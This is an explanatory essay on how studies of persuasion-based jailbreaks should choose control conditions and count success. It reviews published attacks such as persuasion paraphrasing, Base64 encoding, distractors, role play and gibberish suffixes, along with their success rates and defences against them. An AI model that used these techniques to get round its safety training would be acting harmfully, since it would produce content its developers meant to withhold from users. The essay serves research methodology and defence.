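# Control Conditions in Studies of Persuasion-Based Jailbreaks

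## What does it mean to say a prompt persuaded a model?

A persuasion-based jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, using an appeal that works on people, such as a claim of authority, praise, a deadline, or a reminder of an earlier commitment. Several research groups have reported that such appeals raise the share of forbidden requests a model answers. But adding an appeal also makes the prompt longer, usually changes the request's wording, and often comes with extra attempts. To attribute the increase to the appeal itself, a study needs a control condition, which is a version of the prompt that keeps some of those other features but omits the appeal.

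### Refusals, jailbreaks and two ways of counting

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Pretraining on a very large body of writing gives the model its knowledge and most of its abilities, and later training makes it follow instructions. Part of this later work, called safety training, teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* notes that commercial products may also filter what goes in and what comes out. A refusal that a user sees may therefore come from a filter rather than the model.

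In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) defined a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden request by modifying the request. They sorted the replies by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, but did not grade the answers for accuracy. The person or model that sorts replies is the judge, and in most later studies the judge is another language model.

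Two different numbers come out of such tests. Suppose a team puts 100 requests to a model ten times each. The compliance rate is the share of the 1,000 answers in which the model does what the request asks. The attack success rate, or ASR, is commonly the share of the 100 requests that drew at least one such answer. The name is misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, because ASR counts goals met and not attacks that succeed. If a request has a fixed chance p of getting a compliant answer each time, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

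1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an example in which each attempt has a 1% chance of success. Over 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60%, though no single attempt has become more effective.

A reader also cannot convert a compliance rate into an ASR, or the reverse. For example, with a compliance rate of 20% and ten attempts per request, the ASR is 89% if every request has the same 20% chance on each attempt. If half the requests have a 40% chance and the other half have none, the compliance rate is still 20%, but the ASR is about 50%. An ASR is nearly uninformative without the number of attempts, and even with that number it does not show how the successes are spread across requests.

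### Four explanations for one rise

Suppose a model complies with a bare request (the request stated plainly, with nothing added) in 10% of single answers, and in 40% when an appeal surrounds it. What caused the increase of 30 percentage points?

Most readers will assume that the model responds to the meaning of the appeal. For example, when a user claims to be a doctor, the model treats the request as a doctor's.

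A model may also comply simply because the request has been reworded. Safety training covers a limited set of examples, and a request in new words may no longer resemble them closely enough to trigger a refusal. This can happen without any persuasive appeal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that users can sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. In persuasion research, rewording and appeals tend to occur together because the appeal is often added by paraphrasing the request. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used this method and reported an attack success rate above 92% in ten trials.

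A prompt's length or strangeness may also raise compliance. Wei and colleagues tested a prompt type they called distractors, in which many random requests appear in a row. On a set of 32 harmful requests, with one answer to each, GPT-4's compliance rose from 3% for the bare request to 44% with distractors, and Claude v1.3's rose from 0% to 47%. Both models are long out of date, but the result still matters for method because the technique raised compliance by more than 40 points without relying on authority, praise or urgency. Researchers who compare persuasive prompts only with bare requests could not tell whether persuasion or an effect like this one caused the increase.

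The last candidate is the number of attempts. If a researcher tries five versions of an appeal and keeps the best answer, but tries the bare request only once, part of the gap comes from the extra attempts. Some classifications blur the difference between repeated attempts and persuasion. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, classifies simply repeating an instruction until the model complies as persuasion. This is defensible, since people use insistence on each other. But insistence can only work within one conversation, where the model can read the earlier requests. Sending the same words in ten new conversations puts no such pressure on the model and can still produce a success.

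Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a 30-point increase in a jailbreak's success rate might include 12 points from rewording, 10 from the meaning of the appeal and 8 from extra attempts. The effects might not add up this way, though, because an appeal may work only on a request that has already been reworded.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The usual vocabulary for why safety training fails comes from Wei and colleagues, who proposed two failure modes.

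Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to produce plausible text, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. In one test, researchers instructed the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, agreeable phrase. Models learn to follow harmless instructions of that kind, and a refusal is unlikely after such an opening because text that begins agreeably rarely goes on to decline. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the 32 requests under this instruction. When the researchers replaced the agreeable phrase with a neutral greeting, it complied with 6%, close to the 3% for the bare request. So the content of the phrase mattered, not just being told how to begin. The counts are small (seven answers against two), and Claude v1.3 complied with none of the requests under either version.

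Mismatched generalization, by contrast, occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. This gap between the inputs a model meets and those its safety training covered is called distribution shift. The standard demonstration puts the request into Base64, a common way to encode data as letters and digits. In one encoded version, GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests and Claude v1.3 with 38%. Greater capability made models more vulnerable in this case, since the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the input. Its replies were unclear 91% of the time.

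Researchers still sort attacks this way. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses the two categories unchanged, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps them and adds one for attacks on adversarial robustness and another for mixed attacks.

Rewording, length and strangeness fall fairly clearly under mismatched generalization. A model's response to a prompt's meaning usually falls under competing objectives. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts stated purposes such as education or research there, arguing that they stimulate the drive to be helpful and so weaken the safety constraint. Extra attempts fit neither category, because they need only a compliance rate above zero and some randomness in the output.

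However, an effect that comes from a prompt's meaning is not necessarily a case of competing objectives. If safety training included thousands of blunt requests but hardly any from a frightened relative, a model might process the relative's plea correctly and comply because pleas in its pretraining text tend to precede help and nothing in safety training taught otherwise. The increase in compliance would then come from the meaning of the appeal, but it would also be a textbook case of mismatched generalization. Wei's distinction concerns what went wrong in training, whereas a control condition tests which feature of the prompt made the difference, so an experiment can identify that feature without showing what went wrong in training.

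Some researchers have looked for this difference inside models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found two distinct signals in a model's internal activity, one tracking whether a request is harmful and another tracking whether the model will refuse it. Jailbreak prompts generally lowered the refusal signal, but for some of them the harm signal stayed high. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the pattern varied by attack on small open models. Prompts that assign the model a persona suppressed only the refusal signal, automated rewriting suppressed the harm signal, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. This is roughly what one would expect if rewording keeps the model from detecting the harm, while other prompts prevent refusal even though the model still detects it.

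In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found one general pattern across seven attack methods and five models: the attack moves a harmful input toward the region where the model represents safe ones. Their measurement methods differ enough from those of the other two teams to explain some of the disagreement. He and colleagues trained classifiers on the models' internal states, while the other two teams measured signals at chosen positions in the text. All three studies compare jailbreak prompts with ordinary harmful and harmless ones, so they can locate a change inside the model but can't show whether an appeal or the rewording that came with it caused the change.

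### What "responds to meaning" can claim

It is possible to state the claim without supposing that a model believes the doctor or enjoys the praise. (Even Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, who call the behaviour "parahuman", say that models lack subjective experience.) A model responds to the meaning of an appeal if its compliance rate changes with the content of the appeal while the form of the prompt stays fixed. In symbols,

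lift = C(r, a) − C(r, b)

where C is the compliance rate, r is the request in identical words both times, a is an appeal, and b is text of the same length, tone, layout and position without the appeal's content. Two prompts that differ only in the feature under test are a matched pair. The claim is that the lift stays above zero over many such pairs, by more than chance would produce.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing b. Wei and colleagues ran an early comparison using a prompt whose rules barred the usual language of refusal, and GPT-4 complied with 25% of requests. When they inverted the rules, telling the model to consider apologising, it complied with none. The two prompts had nearly the same form, so the content plainly mattered. But the inverted rules push toward refusal, so the gap between the two results overstates the effect of either prompt alone. Here it can only slightly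 overstate the effect of the original rules, because GPT-4 complied with just 3% of bare requests and the inverted rules could lower that by at most 3 points. If the bare rate were 30%, the overstatement could be large.

Replacing one name with another changes a prompt's words as well as its meaning, so an apparent effect of authority might be an effect of one particular famous name. Researchers can check for this by expressing the same content in different words and seeing whether the effect survives. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes such a check in a related setting, where an appeal argues for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and refusal is not involved. The researchers edited 4,391 appeals to replace the name of the wrong answer with a description, turning "Herodotus" into "the Father of History". The edited appeals misled every model less often, though still to a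 substantial degree, so copying the name from the appeal accounted for some of the effect but probably not all of it.

A model can respond to content in the sense defined here without weighing arguments well, for example by complying whenever somebody sounds certain. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), another study of changed answers, includes a case in which the model paid far more attention to confident conclusions than to the reasons behind them. When the researchers masked the words of the conclusion and left the reasoning, the model was no longer persuaded. This test is weaker than it sounds, since an argument without its conclusion might not persuade a person either.

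*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing organisation FAR.AI, reports that resistance to widely available jailbreaks varies substantially between providers and between risk domains. An increase in compliance measured on one model with one type of request is therefore evidence only about that model and that type of request, and more data is needed to generalise to language models as a whole.

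### Why a defender needs to know

A developer who believes that appeals work through their meaning will train the model to resist social pressure, so that neither a claimed credential nor a deadline gets it to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Meincke and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they call the vulnerability "sociological, not technical". If compliance rises because the wording is different or unusual, that training addresses the wrong cause. The developer should instead widen safety training to cover more phrasings and formats, or have a second system restate each request plainly before the model answers it. And if most of the increase comes from extra attempts, the easiest useful measure may be to count a user's retries after a refusal.

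Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a narrow defence can block harmless requests while leaving a model open to other attacks. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play, and it complied with none of the harmful requests under the role-play attacks, including one that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of them. It also refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play format. Yet for every one of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the 28 attacks the researchers counted succeeded. Training against flattery could likewise leave a model vulnerable if flattery wasn't what made the prompts work.

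Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would fix either failure mode. They traced competing objectives to the training objective itself, which rewards staying close to the pretrained model even during safety training. They also expected safety training to keep missing inputs that new capabilities make possible.

Some defences depend less on the answer to this question. Zhao and colleagues built a guard that reads the model's harm signal and ignores whether the model is about to refuse. On persuasion prompts that had got past the model Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to screen text. Such a guard doesn't need to recognise flattery or a false credential, but it does need the harm signal to survive the prompt. Chua and colleagues found that automated rewriting, among other things, suppressed that signal. The signal lost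 in the rewritten prompts came back once the model began to reply, so their method trains the model to link harm and refusal both while it reads the prompt and while it writes the reply.

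## What does each kind of control condition rule out?

The measured effect of a persuasive prompt depends on the control it is compared with. The more the two prompts have in common, the fewer explanations remain for the difference in their results, and a control that lacks only the appeal leaves few. Eight kinds of control cover most of the range, from repeating the bare request to changing a single phrase.

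### Repetition and noise

The easiest control to run repeats the bare request in new conversations, with the same settings and number of attempts as the persuasive prompt. The text never changes, so any success beyond that of a single attempt must come from randomness in how the model picks its words. This control rules out extra attempts as the reason the persuasive prompt succeeds more often, but not differences in length, wording or strangeness between the two prompts.

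Comparing runs that received no intervention shows how much of an apparent effect chance can explain. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed a model its own output for 30 steps, inserted some text partway through, and checked whether the run ended in a different cluster of similar texts from a twin run without the insertion. With 400 inserted tokens (words or parts of words), 67% of runs did. But two runs with no insertion ended in different clusters 35% of the time, which leaves about 32 percentage points for the inserted text. The experiment did not study refusals, but a jailbreak study has to make the same kind of subtraction.

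A researcher can also disturb the prompt without adding anything readable, for example by putting a short string of random letters and symbols beside the request while keeping the request legible. Such noise can raise compliance by itself. If it does so about as much as the appeal, the refusal was probably fragile enough for almost any change to break it. If the noise has little effect, that explanation becomes much less likely. Most other explanations remain open, because random characters don't resemble language and a short string is much shorter than a typical appeal.

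Matching length by counting characters is unreliable because models process tokens, and a random string usually splits into far more tokens than English text with the same number of characters. The alternative is to draw random tokens from the model's vocabulary until there are as many as in the appeal. The model then receives the same amount of input, so this control tests whether quantity alone matters. But the result is a jumble of word fragments that hardly any user would type. If compliance rises, the cause could be the length or the strangeness, and the control shares only its length with a fluent appeal.

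### Filler of equal length

Meaningless filler made of real words is less strange. Kaplanski used 70 random English words from a list that left out emotional, introspective and obviously directive vocabulary. When filler like this replaces the appeal and is cut to the same length, it matches the appeal in length and in its use of ordinary words, but it doesn't form sentences.

In a coherent-filler control, the researcher replaces the persuasive appeal with ordinary prose of the same length on an unrelated subject. If the appeal still produces more compliance, neither length nor fluency explains the difference. The difference could still arise because the persuasive prompt reworded the request, which the filler prompt leaves unchanged, or because the appeal is relevant to the request and the filler is not.

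Kaplanski compared off-topic paragraphs with targeted text, taken from late in a different run, at doses from 5 to 400 tokens. When the model was continuing a text, the off-topic paragraphs led to a different ending in 22–26% of runs at every dose, no more than expected by chance. With targeted text, the rate rose from 42% at 20 tokens to 67% at 400. Comparing several lengths gives better evidence than comparing one, because it shows that adding text made a difference only when the text was relevant. Kaplanski recommends a similar set of conditions for studying how chatbots influence people: a targeted conversation, a general one on the same topic, off-topic small talk, and no chatbot at all.

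An older experiment shows how badly the conclusion can go wrong without filler. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, had models decide whether one sentence follows from another, usually after seeing a small number of solved examples. They put each pair of sentences into one of five kinds of template:

- a proper instruction
- a mildly misleading one, such as asking whether the second sentence paraphrases the first
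- a wildly misleading one, such as asking whether the text is sports news
- an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long
- no added text

The required answers were always "yes" and "no", and Webson and Pavlick also controlled for punctuation, the order of the parts, and whether the template was a question or a statement. Given some examples, the models learned as fast with irrelevant sentences as with proper instructions, and far more slowly with no added text. If Webson and Pavlick had compared instructions only with no text, they would have found that instructions helped a lot, and could easily have concluded that this was because the models understood them.

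I wouldn't assume the result itself holds for current models. The largest model tested was GPT-3, and the one with the most instruction training, T0++, distinguished between all the kinds of template when given no examples. Even so, T0++ scored 78% when the question in the template was whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction.

### Neutral paraphrase

A neutral paraphrase rewords the request, keeps its content and adds no appeal. Ideally, the same writer or rewriting model produces both the paraphrase and the persuasive version, with the same instructions except the one to persuade. The paraphrase then rules out the explanation that new wording alone got past the model's safety training. But a paraphrase is often much shorter than a persuasive prompt, so unless the researcher also matches the length, it doesn't rule out length as the explanation, as a filler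 control does. A paraphrase also gives no reason for the request, and a model might respond to any reason at all.

One paraphrase is not enough, since a particular wording may happen to work well or badly. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) addressed this in a different task, where models predicted which of two online arguments had changed somebody's mind. The method scored each argument six times, using prompts that each described a different persuasion strategy, and averaged the scores. These prompts were longer than a plain request for a score, so the gain might have come from length. The researchers therefore wrote a generic prompt longer than the average strategy prompt, had GPT-5 paraphrase it five times, and averaged the six scores. This baseline controls for length and the number of scores,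 and it doesn't depend on one phrasing. The strategy prompts did better on all four models, by 0.1 to 5.2 percentage points, though the smallest gain amounts to one argument pair out of 807.

### Sham appeal and the photocopier study

A sham appeal looks like a reason but doesn't supply one. In a jailbreak study, it might be "because I would like an answer." It matches the real appeal's grammar, politeness and position, and it tests whether a model complies whenever a request comes with anything phrased as a justification.

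*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) is the human precedent. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one that added no information ("because I have to make copies"). The experimenter had 5 or 20 pages to copy. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

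| Request | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% of 15 people agreed | 24% of 25 |
| Empty reason | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Real reason | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

For small favours, a real reason raised compliance by 34 points over no reason but by only 1 point over an empty one. For large favours, it raised compliance by 18 points over either. The empty reason therefore accounted for nearly all of the effect for small favours and none of it for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people agree out of habit to small favours that come with a reason, and start paying attention to the reason itself once agreeing takes some effort. If models behave similarly, a study that used only mild requests could reach the opposite conclusion from one that used severe ones.

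The data are too thin to support much of this. A statistical critique, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), pools the two favour sizes and gets compliance rates of 37.5% for no reason, 50% for an empty reason and 62.5% for a real one. The benefit of the empty reason is then 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. Among small favours alone it is 33 points with a standard error of 14, which is just over the usual threshold for significance but comes from only 30 people. The whole theory rests on the difference in this benefit between small and large favours, which is 33 points with a standard error of 19. The size of the favour was also not fully random, because it depended partly on how many pages the other person had brought.

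Folkes ran a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), with three studies at copying machines and a fourth with undergraduates. In the first, people agreed less often when the experimenter said they didn't want to wait than when they said they felt really sick. The next two included requests from the original study and did not reproduce its results. Folkes concluded that people do process the reasons they hear. The original researchers replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the popular one that the word "because" is enough to get people to agree. As the 2024 critique points out, Folkes didn't use the same conditions and wording as the original, so this isn't a clean failure to replicate.

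The reluctance to wait is the most useful detail for designing a control. It is a genuine but unattractive reason, and it got less agreement than the original study's requests did. A sham appeal that sounds lazy or evasive could also lower compliance, which would make the real appeal look more effective than it is.

The equivalent control for an instruction is a placeholder, which is an instruction of similar length without the content being tested. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) had models choose a teammate from one of two groups of animals. The larger group had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones and the smaller had 9 and 4, so the proportions were identical. Models mostly chose the larger group. A reminder to compare proportions reduced this tendency and changed the models' internal activity. To check whether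 the change in activity came from the extra length or from being given any instruction, the researchers wrote a placeholder of about the same length that only asked the model to consider both groups and answer clearly. In this task, the placeholder produced smaller or inconsistent changes. In a second task, about whether two events were connected, only the real reminder substantially increased activity related to analysis and causal reasoning.

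I find this convincing about length but less so about instructions in general. The real reminder for the teammate task opened with a warning in capitals and included numbered steps and a worked example. The placeholder was much less demanding, so the two differed in more than topic. The comparison also covers only the models' internal activity, not their choices.

### Matched pair

A researcher might build a matched pair for authority by changing only the user's stated occupation in the prompt, from one with relevant expertise to one without. The two prompts then match in length, tone, layout, the wording of the request and whether they give a reason. The photocopier study's two reasons are close to a matched pair, since only the few words after "because" differ.

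A single pair of prompts can't separate the effect of authority from the effect of one particular job title, so a study needs many pairs. The replacement occupation in each pair also has to be neutral. If it makes the request look suspicious, it lowers compliance in the control, as the inverted rules that Wei and colleagues tested did, and some of the apparent effect of authority comes from that drop.

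### Lift against a named control

An increase in compliance means little unless the study names the control it was measured against. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study found 38% compliance with the persuasive appeal.

| Control condition | Compliance rate | Lift of the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 10% | 28 points |
| Random characters | 14% | 24 points |
| Filler | 18% | 20 points |
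| Neutral paraphrase | 27% | 11 points |
| Sham appeal | 31% | 7 points |

All of these lifts are correct, but reporting that the appeal raised compliance by 28 points would give readers a very different impression from reporting 7. The 28 points are what an attacker gains by using the persuasive prompt instead of the bare request, while the 7 points are what the content of the appeal adds beyond an empty reason.

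I think the right measure of persuasion depends on the claim. If the claim is that models respond to authority, the 7-point difference from the sham appeal is the fairer comparison, because an empty reason contains no authority. If the claim is only that models respond to justifications, the sham appeal subtracts part of the effect under study. Someone who thinks giving any reason counts as social influence would make the same objection and prefer the 11-point difference from the neutral paraphrase.

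Stricter controls also require more data. With these rates, a study would need about 33 answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the 28-point difference between the persuasive prompt and the bare request at the usual significance level. It would need about 720 per condition to detect the 7-point difference between the persuasive prompt and the sham appeal. A study large enough for the first comparison can therefore be far too small for the second. Both figures assume independent answers, so a study that collects repeated answers to the same request would need more.

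In one of Mai and colleagues' experiments, the choice of control changes the conclusion. They tried to alter a small Llama model's choices by adding a signal to its internal activity, built from the ten features that the proportion reminder had changed most. The model's choice of the smaller group rose from 17% to 35%. A random signal of the same strength gave 15%, 20 points lower than the targeted signal. But a signal built from ten randomly chosen features gave 29%, only 6 points lower, which is within chance for about 100 answers per condition. The targeted signal had a clearer advantage over randomly chosen features in the task about connected events, where it lowered the model's average rating on a seven-point scale from 5.94 to 4.48, while the randomly chosen features lowered it only to 5.31.

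### Why the steps are not separate causes

The steps in the invented table add up to 28 points, but this doesn't show how much each factor contributed. The steps are 4 points for disturbing the prompt, 4 for length, 9 for rewording, 4 for having a reason and 7 for the appeal. They would add up to 28 whatever the causes were, because each step starts where the previous one stopped.

The conditions are not nested, because the neutral paraphrase does not contain the filler. The 9-point difference between these two conditions therefore compares a reworded request with a longer prompt that keeps the original wording, and does not measure the effect of rewording on top of length. Some requests that succeed with random characters may also succeed with a paraphrase, in which case the same weakness appears in the table twice.

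The other problem is that the two changes in the example's persuasive prompt, rewording the request and adding an appeal, may interact. The table has no condition with the appeal attached to the original wording. Suppose that condition gave 21%. The appeal would then add 11 points to either wording, and it would be reasonable to treat the two effects as separate. If it gave 12%, the appeal would add 2 points to the original wording and 11 to the new one. Its contribution would then depend on whether it was added before or after the rewording, and 9 of the 28 points would come from combining the two changes. To distinguish these cases, a study needs to test each wording both with and without the appeal.

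### When the control has an effect of its own

All of this assumes that the control affects compliance only through the features it shares with the appeal. Filler often violates this assumption. It can raise compliance by itself, as Wei and colleagues' distractors did, or lower it by burying the request or making the model more cautious. If filler lowered compliance from 10% to 6% in the invented example, the lift would be 32 points against filler but 28 against the bare request, so the supposedly stricter control would make the appeal look more effective.

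Labruna and colleagues found results in both directions. These are the shares of argument pairs that each model judged correctly with a short generic prompt, the six long generic prompts, and the six strategy prompts.

| Model | Short generic | Long generic | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.2% | 57.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 60.0% | 60.6% | 60.7% |
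| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.1% | 58.4% | 61.8% |

The length-matched prompts scored higher than the short prompt on Llama and lower on Gemma. The strategy prompts therefore beat the length-matched baseline by 5.2 points on Gemma and 3.2 on Llama, but beat the short prompt by 1.6 points on Gemma and 7.2 on Llama. Length may not be the whole reason, because the length-matched baseline averages six scores and the short one uses a single score. A reader who saw only the length-matched comparison would still overestimate the strategies' effect on Gemma. Publishing the compliance rate for every condition, including the bare request, avoids this.

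Coherent filler is a less reliable control in conversation because it can have a strong effect of its own, even though the same paragraph did no more than chance in another setting. When Kaplanski's model played both sides of a dialogue, off-topic paragraphs changed where the run ended 76% of the time, against 60% for targeted text and 54% for random words. Each figure comes from only 50 runs and the error margins overlap, but the off-topic text stayed ahead under two other ways of clustering the outputs. Just five tokens of it changed the ending in 62% of runs, probably because an unrelated remark changes the subject and the model follows.

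Supposedly neutral text can carry smaller cues too. Webson and Pavlick found that punctuation had a large effect with irrelevant templates, but proper instructions seemed to suppress that effect. Their bonito example puts the second sentence in quotation marks and follows it with a question mark, which might be enough to prompt a model to answer. In a jailbreak study, an encyclopedia-style paragraph might make the request look like schoolwork, and a careful paraphrase might sound more professional than the blunt original. Either control would then act as a weak appeal, making the measured lift too small.

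Using several texts for each control, and showing how much the results vary between them, makes it less likely that one odd paragraph decides the outcome. Choosing the texts before testing them also helps, because a researcher who tried ten fillers and kept the one with the lowest compliance would give the appeal an unfair advantage. Webson and Pavlick wrote all the prompts they reported before evaluating them, except those in a separate test of punctuation.

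## What do published persuasion attacks compare themselves with?

Papers on persuasion attacks usually compare the persuasive prompt with the bare request, other attacks, or both. These comparisons show how well an attack works, but they can't separate the effect of the persuasive appeal from the effect of rewording the request. The study that started this line of work had no condition designed to separate the two.

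### Forty techniques and up to 400 prompts

Zeng and colleagues compiled 40 persuasion techniques, grouped into 13 strategies, from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. The techniques range from citing evidence to making threats and false promises. The team then trained a paraphraser, a version of GPT-3.5 that rewords a bare request using a given persuasion technique. They trained it on 120 rewordings of a single forbidden request, three per technique.

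The first experiment was a broad scan of 42 requests, three in each of 14 risk categories. The paraphraser wrote 20 versions of every request for every technique, and the team gave the resulting 33,600 prompts to GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. GPT-3.5 blocked the original requests. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were two of the best techniques, each succeeding on more than 60% of prompts in some categories, while threats generally did poorly. Each prompt counted once, so these percentages are compliance rates.

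The well-known success rates come from a second experiment. The team trained a new paraphraser on 230 prompts that had succeeded in the scan and tested it on 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. For each request, they tried the 40 techniques one at a time, each in a new conversation, until the judge classified a response as a success. They allowed ten passes through the list, called trials, so a request counted as a failure only after 400 persuasive prompts. The attack success rate was 92% on Llama 2, 94% on GPT-3.5 and 92% on GPT-4. Two Claude models answered none of the requests in three trials.

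Neither experiment included a neutral paraphrase. The broad scan included the bare request, but its description gives no number of attempts. The main results of the second experiment omit the bare request and compare persuasion with four other attacks. One of these was PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's replies. The team ran 40 parallel PAIR searches of three rounds each, to match the 120 prompts in three persuasion trials. The success rates for persuasion and PAIR were 68% and 30% on Llama 2, 86% and 42% on GPT-3.5, and 88% and 54% on GPT-4.

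Another comparison was with GCG, which uses the internal workings of an open model to search for a string of apparent gibberish that raises compliance. GCG scored 16% on Llama 2, 0% on GPT-4 and 86% on GPT-3.5, the same as persuasion scored on GPT-3.5.

The paraphraser's training examples were written under instructions to use a given persuasion technique and to make the request sound more reasonable and realistic. A rewording can sound more reasonable without using any persuasion technique, and the experiments can't show which of the two helped.

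### What the defence tests suggest about wording

Zeng and colleagues also tested defences against their attack, and a few of these tests come close to being control conditions. In one, ChatGPT rephrased the persuasive prompt before the target model saw it. In two others, a summariser reduced the prompt to its core question. One summariser was GPT-4 with a simple instruction, and the other was a version of GPT-3.5 that the team had trained on persuasive prompts paired with the original bare requests, plus some harmless examples. These are the attack success rates with each defence, based on the ten-trial attack.

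| What the target model received | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Persuasive prompt, rephrased | 34% | 58% | 60% |
| Core question, from GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% |
| Core question, from the trained summariser | 2% | 4% | 2% |

Rephrasing leaves the appeal largely in place. In the paper's example, an emotional plea survives almost line by line. If the appeal alone explained the attack's success, a faithful rewording should reduce that success only slightly, but it reduced it by 32 to 58 points. Part of that drop may come from selection, because the original search continued until a prompt succeeded, and a new version of a successful prompt will tend to do worse.

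The gap between the two summarisers is harder to explain by persuasion, because both were meant to remove the appeal. The trained summariser had also learned to restore the original blunt wording, and with it the attack almost stopped working. GPT-4 had no such training, and its summaries kept nearly half of the attack's success on the two GPT models. This suggests that much of the success on those models depended on a softer version of the request, not on the appeal itself. The evidence is indirect, because a summary can keep parts of an appeal, such as a stated purpose, and the paper doesn't measure how much survived.

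Other defences inserted, swapped or dropped parts of the persuasive prompt. This tests whether the attack still works after its prompt is altered. A noise control would alter the bare request instead.

Telling the models that they were not easily persuaded and knew right from wrong lowered the persuasion attack's success rate to 30% on Llama 2, 12% on GPT-3.5 and 38% on GPT-4. This is not direct evidence that the attack works by persuasion, because the same instruction lowered GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 86% to 0%. GCG's gibberish suffix contains no readable appeal to resist, so the instruction probably made the model more cautious in general.

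Zeng and colleagues instead suggest that the gibberish may itself be a persuasive message that models can understand, and that jailbreaking in general may be a form of persuasion. No control could count against a definition this broad, because if random characters raised compliance as much as a plea did, they would also be classed as persuasive messages.

### How the method fared in other hands

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested the persuasion method, 14 other attacks and the bare request on 29 text models, all now old. It used the five most effective techniques from the broad scan, with one prompt per technique. The original trained paraphraser wasn't public, so a general-purpose model rewrote the requests using instructions and examples. The target models always gave their most likely answer, which removes randomness. The reported attack success rate is the share of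 prompts that succeed, so having five persuasive prompts for each bare request doesn't inflate the score.

On average, models complied less often with the persuasive prompts than with the bare request. On the benchmark's standard requests, the persuasive prompts succeeded 13.9% of the time and the bare request 23.9%. Across all text requests, the figures were 16.6% and about 25%.

That average combines two different groups of models. Thirteen models answered more than 15% of the standard bare requests, and the persuasive prompts did worse on all of them. The rate fell most on Zephyr 7B, from 83.0% to 31.1%. Its developers had not trained it to avoid harmful output. The persuasive prompts did better on 13 of the other 16 models, by less than 7 points in all but one case. The exception was the benchmark's own model trained to resist GCG, where the rate rose from 1.0% to 20.7%. Persuasion can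 add little when a model seldom refuses, and rewriting a request may make it so vague that the answer no longer counts as a success.

The same method scored 92% in one study and 13.9% in another, and much of the difference comes from how the studies counted successes. On Llama 2 7B, which both teams tested, Mazeika and colleagues found that 0.7% of persuasive prompts succeeded, while none of the bare requests did. A prompt with a 0.7% chance of success would succeed at least once in 400 independent attempts about 94% of the time. This calculation only illustrates that both numbers can be right, because the studies used different requests, paraphrasers and judges, and real requests vary in difficulty. The counting behind the 13.9% figure also works against persuasion. If success with any of the five prompts had been enough, that average could have been anywhere from 13.9% to about 63%.

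Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, gave the method more attempts. For each of 50 requests, they drew 25 of the 40 techniques at random, wrote one prompt for each, and counted the request as answered if any of the 25 succeeded. They tried the bare request once. They gave 24 or 25 attempts each to three rival attacks, PAIR, TAP (a branching variant of PAIR) and Crescendo (which escalates over several turns of conversation). Persuasion was the least effective of the four overall, although it tended to do relatively well against the better-protected models.

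This reverses the original ranking of persuasion and PAIR. A likely reason is that Panfilov and colleagues rewrote prompts using models with their safety training removed but no special training in persuasion, while Zeng and colleagues had trained their second paraphraser on prompts that had already worked. If so, the technique's name matters less than which model writes the prompt.

The target models in the 2025 study also ran without randomness, so repeating the bare request 25 times would have produced the same answer each time. The study lacks a control that tries 25 neutral paraphrases of the request, which would give the request without persuasion as many chances to succeed as the attack had.

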